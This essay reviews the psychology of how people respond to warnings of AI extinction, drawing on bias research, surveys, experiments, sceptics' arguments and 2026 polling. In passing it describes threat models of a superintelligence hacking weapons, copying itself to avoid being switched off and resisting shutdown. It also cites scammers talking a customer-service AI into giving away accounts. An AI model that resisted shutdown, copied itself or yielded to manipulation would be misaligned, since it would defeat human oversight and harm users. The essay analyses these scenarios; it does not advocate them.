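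The same shortcut distorts judgements of danger. In a 1978 study that Yudkowsky describes, people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up study found that such errors closely tracked which deaths the newspapers reported. People on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that could happen. Where dams stop the small floods, residents take fewer precautions, and the rare large floods then do so much damage that average yearly damage rises. Yudkowsky infers that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody has seen it happen.

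Availability could also push estimates up, because films have supplied the missing examples. Yudkowsky complains that journalists bring up *Terminator* as though it were a historical precedent, a mistake he calls generalization from fictional evidence. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that the same films will instead lead audiences to group AI takeover with superhero villains and stop taking it seriously.

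People don't seem to put the chance of extinction near zero. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans and Chinese people how likely humanity was to go extinct within about a century, from any cause. The median answer was 5% in two American samples and 15% in a Chinese one. The samples were small (143 to 251 people each), and many people struggle with probabilities. But if these answers are even roughly sincere, most people don't take the lack of a precedent to mean that extinction can't happen.

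Trippenbach's team adds that an AI takeover has no connection to listeners' own lives. They rely on the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they have related it to themselves. Any parent can imagine losing a child, but nobody has a memory that resembles swarms of nanomachines taking people apart. However, the effect concerns memory, and the claim that people who remember a warning will also care about it needs separate evidence.

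### Growth and large numbers

Trippenbach and colleagues also blame exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by repeated multiplication. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles at each step. Someone who saw it go from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, and expected it to keep rising by 4, would predict 36 after ten steps. The true figure is 1,024, half of which is added in the last step.

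In a 1975 experiment by Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria, people who had to extend an exponentially growing series by intuition guessed far too low. Later research found the bias even in highly educated people who knew about it. Trippenbach's team thinks this bias makes scenarios such as *AI 2027* (2025) seem unrealistic, because readers can't feel how fast progress would be if AI systems sped up the development of better ones.

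That may be true of some readers, but others could calculate the growth correctly and still reject the scenario because they doubt that the doubling would continue. Exponential growth bias explains mistakes people make about a growth rate they already accept. The team reports no experiment on AI forecasts that would separate readers who miscalculate from those who doubt the growth would continue.

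People's feelings also don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. When researchers asked people how much extra tax they would accept to save birds from drowning in oil ponds, the average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Kahneman and his colleagues suggested that people picture one exhausted, oil-covered bird and put a price on that image. Similarly, when researchers multiplied the stated number of human deaths from chlorinated drinking water by about 600, the amount people would pay rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

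Psychologists call this scope neglect or scope insensitivity. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch included it in *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, which he wrote as notes in 2018 and published later. Many famous findings about bias had failed to replicate, so he picked ones that had held up well. He pointed out that scope neglect can make people overestimate a risk as well as underestimate it.

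In his notes on AI developers, Critch feared that they would overrate their control over their systems, believe themselves less exposed to harm than their peers, and grow fonder of a system simply by working with it every day. These biases could make someone complacent about a danger right in front of them, so they could explain calm among the people for whom AI is least remote, which distance can't explain.

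Yudkowsky warns readers not to use such a list against anyone who disagrees, and tells them to start with their opponents' factual errors: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?"

### How bad people think extinction would be

The experiments that Yudkowsky had wanted arrived eleven years later. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to compare three outcomes:

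- A: there is no catastrophe.
- B: a catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- C: a catastrophe immediately kills 100%.

Most people ranked A best and C worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between A and B or between B and C. Someone who thinks mainly about the number of deaths should choose the first, since 80% is more than the remaining 20%. Someone who thinks mainly about humanity's lost future should choose the second, because humanity could recover from B but not from C. The researchers describe people who choose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

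Other participants read altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
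|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate victims and overlook the future that extinction would prevent. This supports part of the distance view, since a lost future has no identifiable victims and people seem to forget it until someone mentions it. But reminding participants of that future also hinted at which answer the researchers were interested in, and even then only half of the British participants gave it. The others weren't mistaken if they believed that the deaths themselves are the main evil. The result also doesn't explain inaction, because a person who thinks that killing 80% of humanity is nearly as bad as killing everyone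 has ample reason to prevent both.

In the later study, Coleman and colleagues asked one sample of Americans about extinction by itself, and 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Another sample ranked it against seven other issues, and it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

The researchers then tried to make people appreciate the scale of extinction. Half of 1,000 Americans first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million and said how likely it would have to be to deserve top priority. They then answered the same question about extinction. Considering the city first lowered the median probability they required for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but they were no more likely than the control group to favour extinction prevention over healthcare, education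 or other causes. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by consequences also left priorities unchanged.

Supporters of the distance view can reply that arithmetic could not be expected to produce a feeling, which would fit Loewenstein's theory. A simpler explanation is that many people may sincerely think poverty and illness should come first, since these are certain and happening now.

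### An attempt to bring risks closer

If remoteness stops people from responding, a good story about their own lives should help. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The As-If Machine* with a program that helps people write such stories. The program asks about a participant's circumstances, then uses a language model to write an opening in which a policy problem disrupts that person's life. The participant continues the story for six or seven minutes, and the model offers short continuations to accept or ignore.

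The first of the two experiments, with 1,007 people, was about American science funding. In the story, the participant had to wait 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. Neither experiment was about AI catastrophe. In each, one comparison group read an expert-written story on the same subject, and another used the program to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. The table gives the program's effects in standard deviations.

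| Effect of the personalized story | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the expert story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with the expert story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but support for policy rose much more for satellites than for science funding. Ashkinaze's team suspects that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years. In the science funding experiment, policy support rose among people who knew little about the subject and hardly moved among the rest. But the team didn't vary how settled people's views were, and it changed the attitude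 questions between experiments, so other explanations remain possible.

AI catastrophe could resemble either subject. AI is often in the news, but fewer people may have a settled opinion about extinction. People might also find stories about extinction harder to believe. Participants' most common complaint about the satellite stories was that they were implausible, and one found theirs "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Some participants in the science experiment became so absorbed in their own predicament that they thought less about funding policy. The researchers measured all the effects straight after the task, so they don't know whether any lasted.

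### Opposite predictions about vividness

Making a warning more vivid should increase engagement if the obstacle is distance, but reduce it if the obstacle is fear, because a clearer picture of disaster gives people more reason to look away. The As-If Machine results give limited support to the distance view, since vivid stories about unpleasant events made those events feel closer in both experiments. But an event such as a long wait for a doctor is far milder than extinction, and everyone had agreed to take part, so the results may not apply to people who would avoid such warnings.

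Ashkinaze's team also checked whether people who are easily distressed responded differently. If fear were getting in the way, the stories should have worked less well on them. In one comparison from the science experiment, the stories did less to make the risk feel close to these people than to others, and in one from the satellite experiment they did more. Neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

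The views also differ on what a person feels when turning away. Loewenstein and colleagues recommend recording bodily reactions as well as self-reports. Someone who stops reading about AI because it frightens them should show a faster pulse or sweatier palms before stopping, while someone who stops because they feel nothing about it should show no change. If the distance view is right, more people should engage with a danger as it draws nearer, whereas if the avoidance view is right, some of those who were calm should start looking away.

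Both could be right about different people, or about the same person at different levels of fear. Yudkowsky himself allows that people may look for reasons to dismiss extinction because it is unpleasant. In a 1966 study that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, visitors to a state fair watched films about smoking and lung cancer that were mildly, moderately or very frightening. Those who saw the most frightening films were less willing to have a chest X-ray, but they also cut down more on smoking. A vivid warning about AI might likewise make people less willing to read more but readier to act, so an experiment would have to measure both.

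## The view that doubt is reasonable and that fear inflates the danger

Both explanations so far assume that a warning of extinction deserves a response, and describe what prevented it. A third group of writers thinks that many people heard the warning, found it weak or had something more urgent to deal with, and got on with their lives. Some of these writers add that the believers' reaction is the one that needs a psychological explanation. The two claims are separate, because someone can doubt the danger without thinking that believers are frightened, and fear could exaggerate a danger that is real.

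### Reasons to doubt the forecast

Many doubters offer arguments that anyone can examine without knowing the doubter's state of mind. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restated three objections common in the press as premises and conclusions.

One argument for doubt is that people would have many chances to stop a catastrophe. They would first have to build a superintelligence, then give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker put the argument briefly in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), writing that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker still separates AI safety from AI doom, so his doubts about doom needn't extend to safety.

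Swoboda and colleagues think that only the decision whether to build a superintelligence offers much protection. They define a superintelligence as a system that far outperforms people in nearly every domain, including planning and persuasion. Such a system could make money on the markets, gain access to weapons by hacking and copy itself before anyone could switch it off. Even the decision not to build requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it, and no leading company joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. But much of the reply about the later stages follows from the definition, so someone who doubts that any machine could be that capable has no reason to be persuaded by it.

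Another objection is that AI causes serious harm only in combination with human recklessness, malice or carelessness, so society should address those failings and give little attention to takeover scenarios. Swoboda's team agrees that addressing them would help, but finding out which ones matter most may require studying takeover scenarios. And if every conceivable accident counts as a human failing, the claim becomes true by definition and gives no guidance.

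In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. A new method may work in the laboratory long before hospitals, courts and factories reorganise around it, and that delay gives people time to notice problems and respond. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether its true probability is above zero. They prefer policies that limit damage whatever its source. Their argument is mainly about how quickly society adopts AI, so large improvements in the models would weaken it less than they would weaken an argument about what AI can't do.

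### Doubts that have gone out of date

Some sceptical arguments relied on AI remaining weak. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport complained that believers in superintelligence always fall back on the same step, in which an AI slightly smarter than people builds a smarter one, which builds a smarter one still. He called this "a rhetorical sleight-of-hand", because nobody knew how to make AI anywhere near capable of building cutting-edge computer systems on its own.

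AI now does a good deal of that work. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code in September. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised, so it is fair to object that AI systems aren't doing this "on their own", and none of this proves that progress will accelerate out of control. But it is no longer reasonable to dismiss self-improvement on the grounds that AI can't do the work. Newport remains unconvinced, and titled his September 2026 essay *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*.

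In a June 2026 *New York Times* essay, quoted at length in *Dr. Zeynep Tufekci Clarifies A.I* (Simanaitis, 2026), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci drew the line elsewhere. She wrote that language models "can only assess which answers are probable". Her main example was Meta's customer-service AI, which scammers had talked into giving them control of more than 20,000 Instagram accounts. She made an exception for coding and other work that can be automatically checked for correctness.

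That exception now covers a lot. In November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that an AI system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. AI systems can produce long chains of correct reasoning, so calling their answers merely "probable" no longer describes their limits well. Tufekci's argument is stronger for tasks that have no automatic check. That same month, the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and no model met the group's standard for employees on any task.

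She also wrote that "we can't fully control generative models", partly because nobody entirely understands how they work. People who fear extinction say the same, but they disagree with her about how capable these systems will become.

### "The wrong nightmares"

Other critics object mainly to what the warnings leave out. In March 2023, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and three co-authors responded to the open letter calling for a pause. They urged regulators to address what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power. That June, according to Swoboda and colleagues, Gebru called talk of existential risk a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies, and questioned the credibility of those who had switched from praising AI to warning about it.

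Tufekci made a different case in December 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences. Princeton University's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025) puts her audience at nearly 10,000. In her NeurIPS abstract, *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, she argues that optimists and pessimists both mistakenly treat the arrival of human-level AI or superintelligence as the decisive moment. In her view, technologies usually transform societies by making something people already want cheap, fast and plentiful. This is disruptive because societies often rely on difficulty as proof. A thoughtful letter of application, for example, used to show that the applicant had spent an evening on it. AI that is merely good enough can destroy such signals of effort, honesty and even humanity, whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

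Her historical example is the printing press, which she links to religious wars that she says killed proportionally more people than all later major wars and pandemics combined. The comparison is very bold, and it blames printing for wars that had many other causes. But it also shows that she wants people to fear something else rather than calm down.

After the talk, an audience member objected that everyone already knew about immediate risks such as chatbot addiction. Tufekci replied, "I don't really see these discussions", and said she kept hearing about mass unemployment and human extinction instead. In *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating*, Landymore pairs this exchange with a similar complaint by Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic*. Reisner had heard Bengio speak at the conference. Bengio warned that powerful people might one day use AI to sway public opinion, but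 did not mention that fake videos were already affecting public debate.

A person can worry about both the harm AI already does and the harm it might cause later. In *Are large language models worth it?*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) asks whether people should be building these models at all, and considers both kinds of harm. Critics of extinction talk need a further argument to show that one concern displaces the other.

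### The distraction argument

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct that argument from a *Nature* editorial, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad and remarks by Gebru and others:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
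2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true. For each effect, the team asked whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it and whether it would distract anyone.

| Alleged effect | Does it happen, and is extinction talk the cause? | Would it distract? |
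|---|---|---|
| Hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since money can go to both kinds of problem |
| Executives dominate policy debates | They are prominent, but executives have long been so in other industries | It could, if they resist regulation |
| Companies steer discussion to future risks | There is little evidence that they do so consistently | Somewhat, if they play down current harms |
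| Politicians legislate for the future | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk | In principle |

The second premise assumes that the total amount of attention is fixed, so more attention to one problem means less for another. Swoboda's team doubts this and cites a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown while the risk of extinction was in the news. They accept that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about bias might clean up the data used to train a model, while someone worried about AI takeover might consider that useless.

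This is a fair reply to the strong version of the argument, but it is stated more confidently than the evidence justifies. A few laws and a scandal over one company's image generator can't show what politicians and companies do in general. Steady or rising interest doesn't rule out distraction either. If newspapers printed 100 articles about biased algorithms one year and 120 the next, they might have printed 150, or only 105, if extinction had never come up. Trends can't show which is true, so later researchers ran experiments.

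The argument may also fit individuals better than governments. A government can pay one office to study deepfakes and another to study loss of control, but a chemistry teacher with one free evening a month has to choose. If she spends it on the chatbots writing her pupils' homework, she may be setting sensible priorities.

If talk of extinction distracts people, that is a reason to talk about it less, or differently, but that doesn't make extinction less likely. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could accept that warnings do some harm and still want to give them.

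### Does fear make people believe?

*Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns*, a forum post, makes a sweeping version of the claim that fear produces belief. It starts with negativity bias, the tendency to pay more attention to bad news than to good. It argues that ancestors who watched for predators survived more often, so their descendants notice threats easily and find apocalyptic stories hard to ignore.

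Attention alone doesn't make anyone believe something. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares anxiety to a smoke detector, which its makers set to go off too often because a false alarm does far less harm than a missed fire. Suppose running away uses 1 unit of an animal's energy and being caught is as bad as losing 100. Running is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. An animal that runs from every rustle with a 2% chance of being a predator will run from nothing 49 times out of 50 and still be right to run. It would be mistaken only if it took its racing heart as evidence that a predator was probably there.

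People do seem to make something like that mistake. In 1983 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had participants read a newspaper-style account of someone's death. Afterwards the participants gave higher estimates of how many people die from various causes, including causes unrelated to the story. This is the best support for the claim that fear inflates estimates of risk, and it suggests how to test the claim on AI. If fear drives belief, an unrelated fright should raise people's estimates of the danger from AI, and anxious people should give higher estimates than calm people who have read the same arguments. The forum post includes no such test.

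The post compares people who expect an AI catastrophe with patients who have paranoid personality disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder or schizophrenia, but it gives no figures on how many of these people have any of those conditions. It also says that they imagine AI as malevolent, but the usual argument doesn't depend on malice. In the version that Swoboda and colleagues set out, a system resists being switched off, whatever its goal, because it can't achieve that goal once it is off.

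### Failed prophecies

The post also places AI in a long line of doomsday predictions, from the Book of Revelation and Ragnarök to warnings about cloning and genetic engineering. For *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the best-known research on such beliefs, Leon Festinger and two colleagues joined a small American group that expected a great flood in December 1954. They reported that when no flood came, members who had waited together began to seek converts. If apocalyptic groups behave this way, outsiders have good reason to distrust their confidence.

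But the historian Thomas Kelly examined Festinger's papers and argued in 2025 that the account was false. According to Kelly, the leader recanted and the group soon broke up. Even if Festinger had been right, his study of one group waiting for flying saucers would be weak evidence about researchers who publish arguments and give probabilities.

The many failed prophecies show that people can become certain that the world is ending on poor evidence, but they can't show that the risk of extinction is small, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction. A commenter on the forum post added that societies such as Rome have collapsed, and that AI wouldn't have to threaten extinction to justify some worry.

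Tufekci also cites failed predictions. She told a conference of radiologists, whose jobs AI was long supposed to take, that what people "think, fear, and hope" about a technology tends to differ greatly from what happens (Klenske, 2025, *Why Everyone is Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI*). That should also make people less sure of reassuring forecasts, such as Newport's recent remarks about self-improvement.

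### How alarm spreads

Fear can also grow as it passes from one person to another. In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Paul Slovic and others described how this happens in a framework they called the social amplification of risk. News organisations, officials and campaign groups select the parts of an event that interest them and pass them on, and the public reaction can do more damage than the event. Slovic had earlier pointed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody at the time but led to stricter rules and greater public opposition to nuclear power around the world. The framework also covers hazards that receive too little attention for the number of people they kill, such as smoking, so it can't show whether society is exaggerating or understating the danger from AI.

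The forum post blames online communities for becoming echo chambers for catastrophic ideas. This could happen even if nobody pressured anyone or felt afraid. Suppose a newcomer puts the chance of disaster at 10% and then hears from five worried people. She assumes each person is twice as likely to worry if the danger is real as if it isn't. If the five reached their views independently, her estimate should rise to 78%. If they all got the idea from the same essay, they count as one source, and her estimate should rise only to 18%. If she mistakes the second case for the first, she will become far too confident that the danger is real. The same mistake could just as easily make her too calm in an office where everyone has picked up the same dismissive joke.

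Companies may have reasons to spread alarm. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. The software engineer Ian Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, thinks a handful of companies are using fear to shut everyone else out of the technology. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the industry's constant promises of imminent human-level AI skew the debate about what AI is doing to society. These claims are plausible, since warning that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, and rich companies can follow strict rules more easily than new ones can.

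Swoboda's team replies that executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products, and that alarming the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation. In 2024 whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to keep staff from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted to raise alarm would be unlikely to do this. Many people who signed the 2023 extinction statement had no AI company to promote.

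*Why They Disagree*, an analysis of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, found that technology executives had about 35% lower odds than academics of reaching a pessimistic conclusion about AI rather than a neutral one. This is some evidence against the charge that executives sound alarmed because they profit from it. The evidence is weak, though, because the difference was only marginally significant and covered all kinds of AI risk.

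### What the speakers disagree about

*Why They Disagree* aimed mainly to find where arguments about AI diverge, using three language models to analyse 463 episodes. The models summarised what each guest said about AI and broke every conclusion into premises, adding unstated ones where the argument needed them. They then compared each optimistic conclusion about extinction with each pessimistic one and looked for the earliest premise on which the two conflicted. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, first conflicted on whether people can control advanced AI by designing it well.

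The first version, from December 2025, compared 26 optimistic conclusions with 43 pessimistic ones, and a September 2026 revision compared 87 with 106. The table gives the share of disagreements that began with each kind of premise.

| Kind of premise | 2025 version | 2026 version | Share of all premises (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal: what leads to what | 37% | 40% | 29% |
| Forecast: what will happen | 27% | 26% | 11% |
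| Factual: what is or was the case | 19% | 19% | 39% |
| Definitional: what a word means | 17% | 4% | 5% |
| Moral or evaluative: what is good or bad | 1% | 11% | 17% |

In both versions, about two thirds of the disagreements began with a cause or a forecast. Few began with values, although the share is higher in the revised version, perhaps partly because the category now includes judgements such as whether worrying about extinction is legitimate. In the 2025 version, the researchers expected pessimists to rely heavily on moral appeals, but pessimistic arguments contained a slightly smaller share of moral premises than neutral arguments did.

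This supports the view that many doubters are sincere, because they give reasons that concern the point in dispute, but it can't prove that they are. The method records what people say and assumes only that they are trying to be coherent, so a frightened or self-interested speaker could give equally coherent reasons. Podcast guests are also used to defending their opinions, unlike most people who hear a warning about AI and change the subject.

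Guests explained their opponents' views by psychology or culture in only about 10 of more than 200 chains about extinction. The six who spoke of complacency and denial argued that people don't grasp the danger viscerally and that researchers censor themselves because the risks are unsettling, which combines the distance and look-away explanations. On the other side, one guest blamed the fear of AI on status anxiety among prominent men of science, and another compared it to a new religion, saying that believers make something up when asked how the disaster would happen.

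### What a motive can show

*Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a sceptical talk about AI by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, opens with a story from 1945. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos had to consider whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Enough heat could make nitrogen atoms fuse and release energy, and the physicists needed to know whether the reaction would keep itself going. They calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety. Some of them may have been anxious by nature, and most presumably wanted the test to go ahead, but neither feeling would have changed the calculation.

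If fear made someone believe that AI threatens humanity, and would have done so whether or not it was true, their belief is no evidence either way. Arguments from motive often conclude instead that the belief is false. Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy because it judges a belief by its origin. Someone's doubt is also no evidence either way if their salary or peace of mind would have made them doubt the danger whether or not it was real.

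An expert's motive to raise alarm can be a reason to give a warning no weight, but it isn't in itself a reason to think the danger is smaller. Suppose a listener puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and then hears an expert's warning. If the expert would give that warning 80% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it isn't, the listener's estimate should rise to 31%. If the expert instead runs a company that profits from alarm, and would give the warning 90% of the time in either case, the estimate should stay at 10%. It should fall only if the expert were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was.

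Motives therefore matter most when listeners have to take someone's word for something. Duncan has a point when he heads one part of his essay "A reference check is not an ad hominem". An employer who can't watch a candidate at work is right to ask whether a reference came from the candidate's brother. Most people can't judge whether an AI researcher's estimate of 10% is sensible, so it is fair for them to ask who pays the researcher, what the researcher said before and whether friends all say the same. They should ask sceptics the same questions. One of Swoboda's co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter calling for a pause. That is a good reason to check the team's examples, but it doesn't make their criticism of the distraction argument wrong.

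In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of human-level AI to a group of ideologies with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. If they are right, this history might help explain whose interests the field has neglected, but it can't settle whether people will be able to control a very capable system.

A charge of bias also needs evidence about the person accused. For example, their estimate of the danger might have risen soon after they took a job that depended on it, or they might demand far stronger evidence for conclusions they dislike. Without such evidence, either side can too easily explain away what Helen, the chemistry teacher, believes. If she accepts the warning, one side can say that fear has made her exaggerate the danger, and if she doubts it, the other can say that she is too frightened to consider it. Asking her what evidence would change her mind would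 reveal more than either explanation.

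## Do people turn away? Polls, rankings and searches

If the thought of an AI catastrophe makes people look away, we would expect them to be slow to read about it, talk about it or name it as a worry. The evidence from 2025 roughly fit this pattern. But by autumn 2026 most Americans were telling pollsters that AI might threaten human survival, while few ranked it among the country's most important problems.

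### Low rankings and few searches in 2025

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand stronger AI rules, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people considered the use of AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Yet 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Someone who fears that AI will take their job may well answer "unemployment", so a low rank for AI can understate how much people think about it.

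Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until late August 2025, when they rose after press stories about young people who had died by suicide following conversations with chatbots. Trippenbach's team takes this as a sign that people avoid the topic of extinction but respond to harms they can picture. The data fit the second claim better than the first, because people looked for more information even though a young person's suicide is a very painful subject.

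Searches for one phrase are also a narrow measure of curiosity. Someone might type "will AI kill us" instead, or ask a chatbot. In June 2025 the polling company YouGov (2025) found that 48% of Americans had used AI to look up the answer to a question.

### The warnings of September 2026

Warnings grew much louder the next year. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post that draws on coverage by the BBC, the Guardian and Vox, describes them. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Coxon then told the BBC that people building the technology were frightened and that some had looked at rural property.

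On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress, which Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed. President Trump, by contrast, said on September 11 that he had no concerns about extinction, and a few days later he called such fears a hoax.

The London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico on September 13–15. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who called it "almost certain". About half thought the AI leaders giving warnings believed them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

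CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, reported the highest figure, with 73% of adults very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

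Those four answers add up to 98%, so about 2% of people didn't answer. By comparison, 13% gave no opinion on whether AI would do more good or harm in their daily lives. If many people found extinction too disturbing to consider, more of them would probably have left the question unanswered. But answering takes only a few seconds, and someone could say "very concerned" and then stop thinking about it.

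### Did the warnings change opinion?

SmarterArticles claims that belief in the danger "rose on cue" in September. A good check would be a poll question that the same pollster asked shortly before and after. Our World in Data points out that comparable opinion data on AI over long periods are rare.

In one of the longer poll series, YouGov asks Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The first figure in the table comes from YouGov (2023), the second from YouGov's November poll (2023), the third from a report by MarketingProfs, and the last two from YouGov's 2025 article.

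| Date | Adults surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

Concern fell by ten points after the first wave of warnings, then recovered most of that drop with a six-point rise from March to June 2025, more than a year before Coxon resigned. The margin of error in June was about four points, and if March's was similar, the margin for the difference between them was nearly six (√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7). A change of that size may therefore be partly noise, and it can happen without a week of dramatic news.

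Opinion was also turning against AI in general before September. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. When the Quinnipiac University Poll repeated that question after the warnings, the figure was 53%. This measure showed no detectable change after September, although people can become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to do more harm in their daily lives.

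Comparisons between pollsters are even less reliable. In February 2026, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) put the share at 63%. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press report on a poll of 2,140 adults on September 24–28, put it at 64%. However, 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure, while the later poll recorded almost nobody as unsure. Among Pew's respondents who gave a view, 75% said "too quickly", so the two polls could even suggest a fall.

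Even a perfect pair of polls would show only how the average answer changed. Between any two dates in 2026, Americans were also hearing about a midterm campaign and local fights over data centers, and either could have affected their answers. An average can also hide shifts in opposite directions. If the warnings made a tenth of the public more concerned and led another tenth to dismiss the subject, the average would stay the same and the polls would not reveal that anyone had turned away.

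A panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly, could find them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) runs one, and 1,241 of the 1,320 adults it questioned in June and July 2026 had taken part before. If people who were badly frightened in July paid less attention to AI news by winter than people who had been calm, that would be much better evidence of avoidance than any of the totals above.

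### Concern when someone asks

A poll question about extinction brings the subject to mind, so the answers show what people think when prompted but give little evidence of how often they think about it otherwise. The word "concerned" is also ambiguous, since some people may mean that they expect the disaster and others only that it would be terrible if it happened.

Polls of the same public can therefore give very different results depending on their wording. In the month that YouGov found 46% concerned about the end of the human race, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults how much they worried about AI's negative effects, and 72% worried little or not at all. Only about 4% named AI as the most likely threat to human existence. That autumn, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that 18% of Britons thought first of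 the risk to humanity's survival when asked about AI, while 50% thought first of its effect on everyday life.

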